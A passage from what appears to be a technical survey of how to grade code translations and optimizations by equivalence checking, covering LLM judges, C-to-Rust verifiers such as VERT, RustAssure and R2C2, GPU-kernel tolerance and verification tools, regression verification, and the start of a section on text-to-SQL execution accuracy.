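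Random testing can be slow to find inputs like those that trigger the UTF-16 bug, which occurs only when the text starts with a particular two-byte mark and has an odd length. If a generator picks bytes at random and half of its strings have an odd length, about one string in 131,000 triggers the bug, and finding it with 95% probability takes about 393,000 strings. A coverage-guided fuzzer would keep the first input that reached the UTF-16 code and vary its length. Sumner's team added coverage-guided fuzzing for all of Bun's parsers after merging the port, and 100 billion runs led to about 15 proposed fixes.

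Ladybird's port had no regressions in its tests, but it was also about a twentieth of the size, and bytecode is easier to compare exactly than a program's use of files and networks. The two cases therefore don't show how much the stricter comparison helped.

Some of the differences in Bun were improvements. Prisma, a database company, ran the same script on both versions. The old version leaked memory and passed 900 MiB after about 96 iterations, while the new one peaked at about 118 MiB over 4,096 iterations. One of Bun's own tests failed because it expected an error on very deeply nested input, which the Rust version could parse. A grader who required the same memory use and the same errors would have marked both changes as faults.

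### Language models as judges

Both ports also used language models as reviewers. In Bun's case, each reviewer saw only the changed code, without the writer's reasoning, and was told to assume the code was wrong. One reviewer noticed that a function freed memory that another library was still using, although the code compiled and looked plausible. Such a reviewer is useful if it finds some of the mistakes, but a grader also has to be right when it reports that there are none.

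Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *EquiBench*, tested 19 models on 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent. In the two hardest of the six categories, the best accuracies were 63.8% and 76.2%, where guessing gives 50%. An earlier version of the paper, by Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), gives a full breakdown for 17 models:

| How the two programs differ | Language | Average accuracy | Best accuracy |
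|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed variables | Python | 76.4% | 91.5% |
| Different solutions to one problem | Python | 67.3% | 84.2% |
| Different solutions, variables renamed | Python | 67.0% | 83.2% |
| Heavily optimized machine code | x86-64 assembly | 65.8% | 84.5% |
| Reorganized GPU code | CUDA | 52.4% | 62.3% |
| Deleted code that may have had an effect | C | 47.9% | 68.8% |

OpenAI's o3-mini had the best overall accuracy, 78.0%. On the GPU programs, it identified 90.5% of the inequivalent pairs but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones, so as a grader it would have rejected most correct optimizations. It also wrongly accepted a pair as equivalent after Li and colleagues deleted a command that makes threads wait for each other. It had correctly classified the original pair as equivalent. Differential testing can miss this bug too, because the result depends on the threads' timing.

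Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, tested how well nine language models could judge whether pairs of human-written contest solutions in C++, Java and Python were equivalent. The best model, o4-mini, was right on 80–85% of the equivalent pairs and 83–93% of the inequivalent ones, depending on the languages. Three smaller models labelled nearly every pair equivalent.

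The verdicts were much less informative on harder problems. o4-mini judged 83.0% of equivalent pairs and 5.5% of inequivalent pairs to be equivalent on the easiest problems, compared with 54.2% and 33.3% on the hardest. If half of all candidates are correct, its "equivalent" verdict is right 94% of the time on the easiest problems and 62% on the hardest. When Sun and colleagues asked the model about 900 pairs three times each, its answers varied on 18% of them.

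They then gave two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash, 81 pairs that o4-mini had repeatedly misjudged. Both got 19 of them right, while all three models got 24 wrong. Some of the errors were in the benchmark itself, where "equivalent" means only that both programs passed the contest's tests. The researchers examined 72 failures closely and traced 17 to faulty labels. Neither benchmark study tested the strongest models of late 2026, which probably do better.

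### Judges that run tests

A model can run the programs before it judges them. MatchFixAgent, Ibrahimzada and colleagues' tool for checking translations, first has a model compare six aspects of the two functions, such as control flow, library calls and error handling. A coding agent uses these comparisons to write and run tests in both languages, and tries to repair the translation if it finds a difference. Another agent then weighs the evidence and gives a verdict.

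MatchFixAgent, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached a verdict on equivalence for 99.2% of 2,219 pairs of functions from 24 projects, covering six combinations of languages. Earlier tools reached a verdict on 71.6%, because they fail when a project has no test for a function or when their link between the two languages crashes. A verdict from MatchFixAgent took about five minutes and cost $1.22 on average. It also repaired 50.6% of 265 faulty translations, compared with 18.5% for the earlier tools.

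MatchFixAgent gave many verdicts, but they were not all reliable. It agreed with the earlier tools on 72.8% of the pairs for which both gave a verdict. The researchers settled 145 of the disagreements by hand and found MatchFixAgent right in 60.7% of them. Among those from RustRepoTrans, one of the four benchmarks, it was right in only 12.5%.

The analyses and tests still helped a great deal. On 1,091 pairs where MatchFixAgent and the earlier tools had agreed, accuracy fell by 42.3% when a plain coding agent with the same model worked alone. It seems risky, however, that the control-flow analysis reports equivalence without calling the model when the two functions' control-flow graphs are similar enough. Changing < to <= doesn't change the graph, so another analysis or a test has to catch that mistake.

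If a model claims that two programs differ and supplies an input, the grader can check the claim by running both programs on that input. A claim that they are equivalent can't be checked this quickly. It therefore makes sense to use models to search for counterexamples, and to give an "equivalent" verdict no more weight than the tests that support it.

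## Checking C-to-Rust translations written by language models

A C program can write past the end of an array or keep using memory it has already freed. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) attributes up to 70% of high-severity security vulnerabilities to memory errors like these. Rust prevents them, partly by rejecting risky code at compile time and partly by panicking when a running program uses an invalid index. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory errors made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025. It also estimates that Android's Rust code has about a thousandth as many of these vulnerabilities as the same amount of its C and C++ code.

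These guarantees apply only to safe Rust. In a block marked "unsafe", a programmer can use raw pointers much as in C. Translators that follow fixed rules, such as C2Rust, preserve what the C program does but produce mostly unsafe code. Language models write safer, more readable Rust, but they make mistakes that a reviewer can easily overlook, such as changing a minus sign to a plus.

The C program is the natural specification for a translation because it is usually the only complete description of what the software does, and because users already depend on its behavior. Most translation projects compare the two versions only by testing. *AdaTrans* (2026), for example, defines equivalence as producing the same output on a set of test cases. Three tools check more than this: VERT, RustAssure and R2C2.

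### The same data in two layouts

All three tools must first establish when a C value and a Rust value are the same, because the two languages store data differently. In C, a list of integers is often stored as the address of its first element, with the length in a separate variable. In Rust, it is often a Vec, a record that contains the address, the length and the available capacity. C marks the end of a string with a zero byte, while Rust stores the string's length. C uses a null pointer to mean "nothing", while Rust uses a type called Option.

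A byte-by-byte comparison of memory would therefore reject nearly every good translation. R2C2, the tool that Kim and colleagues built, relates these pairs through the abstract value that both sides represent:

| Abstract value | In C | In Rust |
|---|---|---|
| List | Array, or pointer with a length | Array, slice or Vec |
| Text | Characters ending in a zero byte | String slice or Vec of characters |
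| Record | Struct | Struct |
| Table | Two-dimensional array | Vec of Vecs |
| Open file | FILE pointer | File |

### VERT

*VERT* (Yang, Takashima and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of the layout problem by comparing two Rust programs. A standard compiler turns the C program into WebAssembly, a low-level format that web browsers can run. A rule-based tool called rWasm then turns the WebAssembly into Rust. The result should behave like the C program, but it reads like assembly language, so VERT uses it only as the reference. A language model separately writes a readable candidate translation.

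VERT has to find where the inputs enter the unreadable program. It starts from a sample call, such as reversing the digits of 123 to get 321. It changes these numbers to 456 and 654, repeats the conversion and looks for the constants that changed. It then replaces those constants with variables so it can give both programs the same inputs.

The comparison has three stages, each with a limit of two minutes. VERT first tries random inputs. It then uses Kani, a model checker for Rust, to cover all the inputs it can generate, up to a fixed number of loop iterations. In the last stage, Kani must also prove that no run needs more iterations. If the candidate fails, the language model tries again, up to 20 times, with any counterexamples added to its prompt.

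Yang and colleagues tested VERT on 520 C programs with Claude 2, a model from 2023:

| How Claude 2 worked | Passed random tests | Passed bounded check | Passed full check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 49 | 6 | 0 |
| Repeated attempts and automatic repair of compiler errors | 195 | 29 | 4 |
| The same, with counterexamples in the prompt | 209 | 193 | 15 |

Adding the counterexamples hardly changed how many programs passed the random tests, but many more then passed the bounded check. Few passed the full check because Kani has to unroll every loop completely. Of the programs that Kani could not verify, 86% contained a loop over their input.

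Pointers made the task much harder. For 14 pointer-heavy excerpts from real C projects, seven translations passed the random tests. Two of those also passed the bounded check, and Kani ran out of time on the other five. The researchers tried to verify these five by hand with a different tool and succeeded with three, but one 15-line function that reads an integer from text needed 92 lines of specification and proof.

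### RustAssure

*RustAssure* (Bai and Palit, 2025) compares the original C function and its Rust translation directly. It compiles both to LLVM IR and runs them with KLEE, a symbolic execution engine, to get a formula for each output. It then represents each formula as a graph and counts the changes needed to turn the C graph into the Rust graph. If the count is zero, the outputs match.

To align the data, the tool makes the Rust compiler lay out structs as C does. It treats an Option around a pointer as the pointer, and it follows the address inside a String or Vec to compare the contents. It also removes operations that the Rust compiler adds. For example, when both versions of a function add 40 to a character code, the Rust graph contains extra steps that extend the number for an overflow check.

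RustAssure treats the results of calls to other functions as unknown, so it can check one function while others still fail to compile. This was useful in the experiments, where GPT-4o produced compilable code for 158 of 176 functions from five C libraries. Of the 328 output values in those functions, 237 (72%) matched between the C and Rust versions.

Bai and Palit found 20 faulty translations across four models, not counting trivial failures such as empty functions. One C function sets a block size whenever it receives a valid pointer. GPT-4o's version sets it only if the old size was not 0, so a test that starts from a nonzero size would miss the mistake.

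Another faulty translation is of a C function that decodes characters. When the input is invalid, the C function returns −1 and stores the input's first byte for the caller. The Rust version also returns −1 but stores a half-decoded value. The library's own tests missed this bug because they checked only the return value.

Comparing graphs can also cause false alarms, because two formulas with different graphs may always give equal results. Bai and Palit chose this method because it was simpler to implement than querying a solver. When they checked the results for two libraries by hand, about 86% and 88% of the reported differences were real bugs. A match doesn't prove that the two programs are equivalent, because the tool fixes the length of some inputs at 100 elements and stops exploring after three hours.

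### R2C2

R2C2, which Kim and colleagues presented in November 2026, tries to prove that the Rust program refines the C program on every valid input, with no limit on loop iterations. It works in five steps:

1. An AI agent pairs the C arguments with the Rust arguments and chooses an abstract value for each pair. The user can restrict the inputs, for example to positive integers.
2. Ordinary compilers turn both programs into LLVM IR.
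3. R2C2 generates the theorem and most of the proof. The theorem gives both programs the same abstract input, stored in each language's own layout, and compares the results as abstract values.
4. A second agent writes the rest as a simulation proof, or proposes a counterexample.
5. The proof assistant Rocq checks the proof. If there is a counterexample instead, R2C2 runs both programs on it and discards it if the C side reaches undefined behavior.

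In one example, a C function copies a list into a local array, sorts the copy and compares neighboring elements to look for duplicates. The Rust version copies the list into a Vec, sorts it and examines each window of two elements. The proof first shows that the array and the Vec hold the same list. The two sorting functions take different arguments, but both are specified to produce the same elements in sorted order, so the lists still match after sorting. For the loops, the agent needs the invariant that when the C loop is at position i, the Rust window starts at i − 1.

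The translation can therefore use idiomatic Rust. The Rust code in the Ladybird port, by contrast, had to reproduce details such as the C++ version's register assignments.

The first agent's pairing of arguments becomes part of the theorem, so Rocq cannot check whether the pairing is right. Suppose a C function computes a − b and its Rust translation wrongly computes b − a. If the agent paired C's a with Rust's b and C's b with Rust's a, R2C2 could prove the wrong translation correct. The pairing is much shorter than the proof, so a grader should review it. The verdict also depends on R2C2's model of LLVM IR and its descriptions of library functions.

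### A comparison on 519 programs

Kim and colleagues ran all three tools on 519 C programs from VERT's benchmark. Most solve small algorithm problems, and their average length is 13.3 lines. GPT-6 Sol translated them into Rust, and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the proofs.

| Tool | Accepted | Reported a difference | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2C2 | 486 | 26 | 7 |
| VERT | 158 | 132 | 229 |
| RustAssure | 147 | 74 | 298 |

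"Accepted" means a complete proof for R2C2, but only that the other two tools found no difference within their limits.

VERT reported counterexamples for 120 of the translations that R2C2 proved correct, and all 120 were false:

- **Invalid inputs (65).** VERT might, for example, give a function an array together with the wrong length, so that the function read past the end.
- **Strict equality (32).** VERT required identical results where refinement would have been enough. It rejected Rust programs that panic where the C program has undefined behavior.
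- **Faulty preparation (23).** VERT changed the program before checking it, for instance by replacing 64-bit floating-point numbers with 32-bit ones.

The first two groups come from the choice of domain and relation, so a better solver would not eliminate them. RustAssure reported differences for 68 of the proved translations. In some cases it had failed to pair the arguments, so the two programs received different inputs. In others it compared incomplete graphs after running out of time.

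Of R2C2's 26 counterexamples, 3 were genuine and 23 were false alarms. Signed overflow caused 20 of the false alarms, and reading past the end of a row in a two-dimensional array caused the other 3. Both are undefined behavior in C, but the C compiler had already given them a definite result in LLVM IR. In one program, adding 1 to the largest possible integer wraps around in the compiled C code, which then allocates a huge array, while the Rust version panics.

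A translation with a false counterexample is still unresolved, because R2C2 hasn't proved it correct. The fair score for GPT-6 Sol is therefore 486 proved, 3 refuted and 30 unresolved, so between 93.6% and 99.4% of the translations are correct. A grader who counted every counterexample as an error would wrongly mark 23 translations as refuted. Reviewing 26 counterexamples by hand is manageable, and a person can then exclude the overflowing inputs and run the proof again. R2C2 currently offers only a short list of input restrictions, so excluding some of these inputs would require extending that list.

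The comparison favors R2C2 in two ways. VERT had two minutes for each of its two checks, while R2C2 took 23.3 minutes on average for the translations it decided. Kim and colleagues also chose which data layouts and library functions to support by looking at this benchmark. All seven of R2C2's failures involved unsupported features, which would probably be more common in other code. Four of the seven programs used recursive structs, the usual way to build linked lists and trees in C.

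R2C2 cost an average of $2.91 per decided translation, with a median of $1.09. The most expensive program, which has three nested loops, took 5.6 hours and cost $44.31. On seven hard programs, the stronger model GPT-6 Astra averaged 150 minutes and $156, compared with 193 minutes and $27 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

### The three genuine errors

One of the three incorrect translations fails on a text of 2^32 + 3 characters, or about 4.3 billion. The C function stores the text's length in a 32-bit integer, which keeps only the lowest 32 bits, so the stored length is 3. It creates an array of four elements and processes the first three characters. The Rust function calculates the same wrong length and creates an array of the same size, but it loops over the whole text, so it runs past the end of the array at the fourth character and panics.

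Ordinary tests would almost never include such a long text, and VERT unrolled each loop at most 14 times. A proof must cover this case because it has to show that every array index is valid. The C program silently ignores almost the entire text, which is hardly what its author wanted, so the panic counts as an error only because the C program is the specification.

The other two errors concern running out of memory. The C programs request memory with calloc, which returns a null pointer if none is available. The function then returns normally, and its caller can check for the null pointer. The Rust versions use vec!, the usual way to create a Vec, and vec! panics if the allocation fails.

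This makes the translations incorrect only if the grader treats a failed allocation as observable behavior. It matters in an operating system that has to keep running when memory is short, but most developers would accept the panic in a small command-line tool. Kim and colleagues note that they could change their library models so that allocation never fails. Without the allocation cases, the only known error in 519 translations occurs only with an input of more than four gigabytes. Programs this small are therefore too easy to translate to show much about how often current models make mistakes.

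### Real codebases

As a larger test, Kim and colleagues applied R2C2 to a 312-line C library for the QOI image format. The library has four functions, which read, write, encode and decode images. R2C2 proved the translations of the reading and writing functions, which call the other two. The proofs took 12.6 and 7.0 hours.

The library also uses files, so the proof has to cover file operations as well as return values. R2C2 records opening, reading and closing a file as events, and the two programs must produce matching events. This is stricter than most users need, because the proof fails if the C program reads a file in several pieces and the Rust program reads the same data at once.

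QOI took about 3.8 minutes per line of C, roughly twice the average for the small programs. At that rate, a codebase of 112,000 lines would need about 290 days of agent time. Agents could share the work, but bigger programs have more complicated data structures and more interactions between functions, so the actual time could be much longer.

Projects of that size currently rely on tests. According to DARPA's *TRACTOR*, the US defense research program behind Okhravi and colleagues' benchmark aims to translate C into Rust automatically, and as well as a skilled developer would. Arvinte and Cornelius at Intel are building a translator called IDEAS for this research program. IDEAS uses a language model to translate one function or data structure at a time. It then wraps the new Rust code in the old C interface, puts it into the C program and runs the available tests on the hybrid.

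For data structures, the model also writes functions that convert the C layout to Rust and back. A round-trip test checks that these conversions lose no information. This test can be useless if the same model writes converters or tests that always pass.

IDEAS translated 80 C projects of 150 to 3,000 lines from the TRACTOR benchmark. With test results as feedback, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed every test on 75 projects and GPT-5.4 on 70. Some projects have only a single test, so a perfect score can be very weak evidence that the Rust behaves like the original C.

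Intel also tried translating a program without tests. Claude Opus 4.6 turned about 112,000 lines of C, for a command-line program built on the version-control library libgit2, into safe Rust that compiled. The help command worked, but others crashed immediately. The model had left several file operations as empty stubs, and one comparison checked whether two objects had the same address instead of the same contents. After eight hours of a developer's time and $6.50 in model costs, the official benchmark script ran without crashing and one important command gave exactly the right output. Other commands may still contain errors that nobody has looked for.

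A model can also write the missing tests. Arvinte and Cornelius asked Claude Mythos Preview to test 68 C libraries from the same benchmark as thoroughly as possible without triggering undefined behavior. Its tests covered 88% of the branches on average, for about $13 per library. They worked as well as expert-written tests when used as feedback for the translator. Google's security team has replaced the C image library giflib in production software with an AI-assisted Rust version and checked it by differential fuzzing. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the translation still needed human oversight.

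Researchers are still working on stronger checks for larger programs. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* describes another TRACTOR project, which pairs a translator with an equivalence checker for concurrent programs. The checker builds on Vellvm, the formal model of LLVM IR from which Kim and colleagues developed theirs.

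## Checking optimized and refactored code against the original

An optimized or refactored program often uses the same language and data layout as the original, so the grader seldom has to work out which values correspond, as it would for a translation from C to Rust. But an unchanged copy of the original would pass an equivalence check, so the grader needs a second score for the intended improvement, such as speed or structure.

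A slow, obvious program makes a good specification for a fast one, because its author can write it purely for clarity. Cryptographic code, for example, often has to choose between two 64-bit values a and b according to a secret bit k. The obvious reference returns a if k is 1 and b otherwise. Its running time may depend on the branch it takes, which could reveal the secret. Four machine instructions do the same job without a branch:

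```
neg k       ; k = -k: all zeros if k was 0, all ones if k was 1
xor a, b    ; a = a XOR b
and a, k    ; a = a AND k
xor a, b    ; a = a XOR b, the result
```

If k is 0, the third instruction clears a, and the last one gives b. If k is 1, the third instruction changes nothing, and the last one gives (a XOR b) XOR b, which is a. These two cases prove equivalence for all 2^129 inputs. The domain has to exclude other values of k, since k = 2 would mix bits from a and b. The proof ignores running time and would still hold if a model replaced the four instructions with the branch, so timing needs a separate check.

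### Correctness and speed as separate scores

*KernelBench* (2025) tests how well models rewrite programs from PyTorch, a neural network library, as faster code for graphics processors (GPUs). Its main score, fast_p, is the share of tasks on which the rewrite is correct and more than p times as fast as the original. If 80 of 100 rewrites are correct and 30 of those are faster than the original, fast_0 is 80% and fast_1 is 30%.

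Xu and colleagues also assess correctness and performance separately in their benchmark, where agents add missing optimizations to LLVM. Alive2 checks whether the optimized code refines its input, and another tool estimates how many processor cycles and basic operations each version needs. One task starts from a report that LLVM fails to simplify the lowest bit of "4 shifted right by x" to the test x = 2. The agent has to turn this case into a general rule. The researchers test how general and safe each rule is on up to 1,000 variants of the original test programs.

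LLVM's own tests rejected a correct simplification and accepted redundant code. One test adds eight copies of a one-bit number, which always gives 0 in one-bit arithmetic. An agent's patch simplified the sum to 0, but the test failed because it required a particular, longer sequence of instructions. Another patch passed its tests even though it repeated a comparison that the program had already computed.

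| Author of the patch | Correct and not slower | Faster than without the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Human developers | 98.4% | 16.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.5% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.7% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 9.0% |

The values in the first column are high partly because a patch that leaves a program unchanged counts as correct and not slower. The agents' most common failure was writing a rule so narrow that it did nothing on programs that the human patch improved. The values in the first column therefore don't show the main difference between Sonnet and the human developers. Alive2 found wrong rewrites by Gemini 3 Flash in 4 of the 19 tasks and by GPT-5.4 in 5, but none by Sonnet or the humans.

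### Vectorized loops

Compilers often refuse to vectorize a loop because they cannot prove that processing several array elements at once is safe. A language model can try anyway and leave the proof to a checker. Output tests and Alive2 together gave these results for GPT-4's versions of the 149 loops in *LLM-Vectorizer*:

| Result | Loops | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved, within the loop bound | 57 | 38% |
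| Refuted by output tests | 24 | 16% |
| Refuted by Alive2 | 37 | 25% |
| Unresolved | 31 | 21% |

The proved versions ran up to 9.4 times as fast as compiler-optimized code, although some were slower.

One refuted candidate was GPT-4's rewrite of a loop that reads an array c only where another array, b, is not positive. The rewrite always reads eight elements of c and discards those it doesn't need. If every element of b is positive, the original never reads c, so a caller may pass an invalid pointer for it, and the rewrite would then read invalid memory. A test that compares outputs misses this error if it gives every array enough memory.

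The 57 proofs depend on restrictions on the domain. The first is that different arrays never overlap. Suppose the loop computes a[i] = b[i] + 1, and b starts one element before a in memory. Each b[i] after the first is then the element of a that the loop has just written. If b[0] is 0, the original writes 1, 2, 3 and so on, while the vectorized version reads eight old values before it writes anything. Without the restriction, Alive2 correctly reports a counterexample.

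The proofs also assume that the number of iterations is a multiple of the number of elements processed at once, usually eight. On an array of 10 elements, a candidate that always advances by eight processes 16 and writes past the end. The proofs don't cover that case, so a grader should also test lengths such as 7, 9 and 10.

*AutoVecCoder* (2026) describes a later system, VecTrans, in which the model instead rewrites a loop into a form that the compiler can vectorize. This should make the model's rewrite easier to check, because neither version of the loop contains vector instructions.

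### GPU kernels and numerical tolerance

A GPU kernel is a function that thousands of threads run at once, each on its own part of the data. KernelBench compares a model's kernel with the PyTorch original on five random inputs of a fixed size. Each output number passes if

**|candidate − reference| ≤ atol + rtol · |reference|**

where atol is an absolute tolerance and rtol a relative one. According to *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026), KernelBench sets both to 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and 0.01 for 16-bit numbers.

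The comparison needs a tolerance because the result of floating-point addition can depend on the order of the terms. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because representable numbers of that size are 8 apart. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Fast kernels nearly always reorder sums to divide the work among threads, so requiring bit-identical outputs would reject most correct kernels.

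No single tolerance works for every kernel or every input. *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026) measures how much tolerance correct versions of one 16-bit normalization kernel need to pass. On ordinary random inputs, 0.00625 was enough, but inputs whose values were nearly all alike or close to zero needed 0.125, 20 times as much. A tolerance of 0.125 would hide many bugs on ordinary inputs.

*MKEvolve* (2026) reports that for an attention block, a central part of language models, an absolute tolerance of 0.001 rejected every correct output, while 0.01 missed two of five bugs. The researchers propose checking each intermediate result against its own tolerance, based on the errors that correct code makes at that step. This catches mistakes that later steps would partly cancel, but it works only if the candidate computes the same intermediate results as the reference.

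The tolerance can also distort the speed score. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) argues that 0.0001 is too strict for kernels that reorder long sums, and uses 0.001 instead. The stricter limit keeps solutions to tasks with long sums from counting as correct, which raises the average speedup of the remaining solutions even though no kernel runs faster.

An absolute tolerance is too loose when the correct outputs are tiny. In one KernelBench task they average about 0.0000025, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes. For low-precision kernels, *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026) instead requires a set share of the outputs, such as 95%, to meet a tight limit. This rule allows a few large rounding errors, but it could also accept a kernel that gets the last 5% of an array wrong.

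Random inputs can fail to expose an incorrect kernel. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a function that returns x − 2 if this is positive and 0 otherwise. If the test inputs all lie between 0 and 1, a kernel that always returns 0 passes. After writing targeted tests for a sample of kernels, the researchers concluded that KernelBench overestimated the share of correct kernels by 31%.

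Better testing can fix some of this. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) describes a tester that varies the input size and computes the reference in 64-bit arithmetic. The tester caught all nine buggy kernels in a small collection and passed all 15 correct ones. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) adds requirements that can be checked without a tolerance: repeated runs must give identical results, infinities and invalid numbers must carry through to the output, and the kernel must work for other input sizes. This verifier rejected 1,487 kernels that the standard check accepted. Some of those may be correct for their task, since a kernel written for one fixed size needs to handle others only if the domain includes them.

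### Comparing formulas instead of numbers

An equivalence checker can avoid tolerances by treating every number as an exact real number. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presents Volta, the first such checker for GPU kernels. Volta runs both kernels on symbols, gets a formula for each output and decides whether the two kernels' formulas are equal.

Their main example is softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The reference follows the definition:

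**yᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + … + e^(x_N))**

The fast version reads the list once. It keeps the largest number so far, m, and a running sum, d. When it reads a new number v, it sets m′ to the larger of m and v and updates the sum:

**d′ = d · e^(m − m′) + e^(v − m′)**

At every point, d is the sum of e^(xⱼ − m) over the numbers read so far, because the factor e^(m − m′) replaces m with m′ in every old term. At the end, the kernel returns e^(xᵢ − m)/d. Multiplying the top and bottom by e^m gives the reference's formula. Volta works with a fixed N, such as 4, and compares the resulting formulas directly, so it doesn't need this argument.

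The fast version is also numerically safer. In 32-bit arithmetic, e^100 is too large to represent, so if every x is 100, the reference divides infinity by infinity and returns an invalid number. The fast version computes e^0 and gives the right answer. Volta treats the two as interchangeable, so it would also accept a model's change from the fast version back to the reference. Code proved equivalent over the real numbers therefore still needs numerical tests.

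Volta compares each block of threads with the corresponding block in the reference, so it cannot check a kernel that divides the work differently. Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026), in *The Output-Space Hypothesis*, remove this restriction with a tool called Dirigo, which also accepts PyTorch programs as references. Dirigo picks one output element, traces it back to the inputs that affect it, and asks an SMT solver whether the two programs can ever differ there. They ran it on 6,988 AI-written solutions to KernelBench tasks, all of which had passed the benchmark's tests:

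| Result | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Every output element proved | 1,646 |
| At least five elements proved, no bug found | 1,695 |
| Bug found | 600 |
| Out of time | 1,175 |
| Unsupported | 1,872 |

In one buggy solution, a loop that adds up 64 partial sums stops a step early and loses half of them. The next operation, GELU, turns strongly negative numbers into almost 0. Random inputs produced sums that were strongly negative with or without the missing half, so the final results hardly differed from the correct ones. In a simulation of 400,000 outputs, the largest difference was 0.0005, far below the tolerance of 0.01. The solver can look for inputs that make the sum positive, which makes the mistake obvious.

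Of the 600 bugs, 374 are violations of GPU programming rules, such as two threads using the same memory without coordinating. The other 226 are wrong computations, and Biberstein and colleagues confirmed each by running both programs on the counterexample. Dirigo found 218 of these at the first output element it checked, so a quick partial check is a good way to find bugs. It doesn't prove that the programs are equivalent, though, since one bug appeared only after 1,289 elements.

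Vu and Tan (2026), in *RACER*, applied a similar method to 2,408 kernels from 41 open-source projects. They found 82 bugs, 76 of them previously unknown, and developers or other contributors have confirmed 41 of the new ones. Thirty of the 82 fall into four groups that ordinary output tests tend to miss:

| Why tests miss the bug | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It needs a rare input value | 7 | A function treats inputs exactly equal to a threshold wrongly |
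| The result depends on something the tests never vary | 11 | A kernel adds its sum to memory that it never set to zero |
| The damage is outside the output | 6 | A kernel writes 4,096 results into an array of 64 |
| The error is below the tolerance | 6 | A formula adds a small constant instead of subtracting it |

In the last example, a normalization kernel stores r = 1/√(v + ε), where v is the variance and ε is a small constant. To recover v, it should compute 1/r² − ε, but it computes 1/r² + ε, which is too large by 2ε. If correct kernels make rounding errors of the same size, no tolerance can separate this mistake from rounding, but the two formulas still give different results in exact arithmetic. Vu and Tan judge that even a tester that tried every possible input array would find only 47 of the 82 bugs.

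RACER proved 1,698 kernels (71%) equivalent to their references for at least one input size and found no sign of a bug at the other sizes it tried. It could not run 499 kernels (21%), mostly because of unsupported features. An AI agent wrote the simple reference for some kernels. For those kernels, a counterexample shows only that one of the two programs is wrong, and somebody has to find out which.

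### ProofWright

Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2025), in *ProofWright*, have language models write proofs about GPU kernels. Their system works in four steps:

1. A model adds annotations to the kernel that state which memory each thread may read or write. A program verifier called VerCors then checks that no thread leaves its arrays or conflicts with another thread.
2. An ordinary program translates the PyTorch reference into a definition in the proof assistant Rocq.
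3. A model writes a second Rocq definition, which describes what the kernel should compute, and proves that it equals the first.
4. A model translates this definition into a VerCors annotation, and VerCors checks that the kernel satisfies it.

No tool checks the translation in step 4, so the researchers compared the annotations with the Rocq definitions by hand. In one of the paper's examples, the model proved in Rocq that the function ReLU, which returns x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, equals (x + |x|)/2. But the printed annotation and kernel both use x + |x|/2, which gives 3 instead of 2 for x = 2. The verifier would still accept the kernel, because it matches its annotation. This may be a misprint, but it is the kind of error the hand check has to catch.

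On KernelBench's 100 simplest tasks, ProofWright proved 74 kernels free of memory errors and thread conflicts. It proved only 14 equivalent to PyTorch, and in all 14 each thread computes one output element on its own. Kernels whose threads combine results, such as sums, were too hard. People also had to write annotated examples for the model and review the guide it compiled from its successful proofs.

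The newer checkers, Dirigo and RACER, need no annotations and can handle many kernels that combine results across threads. But their proofs apply only to fixed input sizes, while a VerCors proof can cover arrays of any length. A grader who knows the sizes in use will usually find Dirigo and RACER more useful.

### Refactoring and regression verification

Refactoring changes a program's structure and should preserve its behavior. Regression verification takes advantage of the fact that the original and refactored versions share most of their functions. Godlin and Strichman's method compares the versions function by function, starting with functions that call no others. Once it has proved the two versions of a function equivalent, it treats that function as a black box in all its callers, assuming only that equal arguments give equal results.

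A black box can cause a false alarm because it hides facts needed for the proof. Suppose the old version of a program calls larger(a, b), which returns the larger of two numbers, and the refactored version calls larger(b, a). These calls always give the same result, but the solver can't infer this without the function's code. It may assume that larger(3, 5) is 5 and larger(5, 3) is 0, and report a = 3, b = 5 as a counterexample. Running both versions on these inputs shows that the counterexample is spurious. The checker can then replace the box with the function's code and try again.

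Comparing each function separately can also be too strict. Suppose a model rewrites a helper that halves an integer, so that −3 gives −1 instead of −2. If the program only halves array lengths, its behavior hasn't changed, but the two helpers differ. The grader has to restrict the helper's domain to nonnegative integers and check that every caller passes only those.

Ramos and Engler suggest comparing a program with an identical copy as an easy way to test the checker itself. Any difference the checker reports must come from the compiler or the checker, and they found errors in both this way.

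Large rewrites still rely on tests. In *From Reading Code to Reading Spec*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) have a model describe a whole codebase in structured English and then rebuild the code from the description alone. They define equivalence as equal output on every input, but they measure the share of the original's passing tests that the rebuilt code also passes. The model repairs the code over several rounds using the same tests, so a grader should keep some tests hidden from the model. Regression verification could also cover the functions that a solver can handle.

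## Grading text-to-SQL: query equivalence and execution accuracy

A text-to-SQL system turns a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data from databases. A benchmark for this task pairs each question with a database and a hidden reference, the gold query, which a person wrote to answer the question.

*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why a system's query may differ from the gold query. The system's query may be wrong, the gold query may be wrong, or the question may have more than one reasonable reading.

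### Execution accuracy

The simplest score, exact match, compares the text of the two queries. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) points out that a candidate gets zero if it merely lists the same conditions in a different order. Most benchmarks therefore use execution accuracy. The grader runs both queries on one test database and accepts the candidate if the results match:

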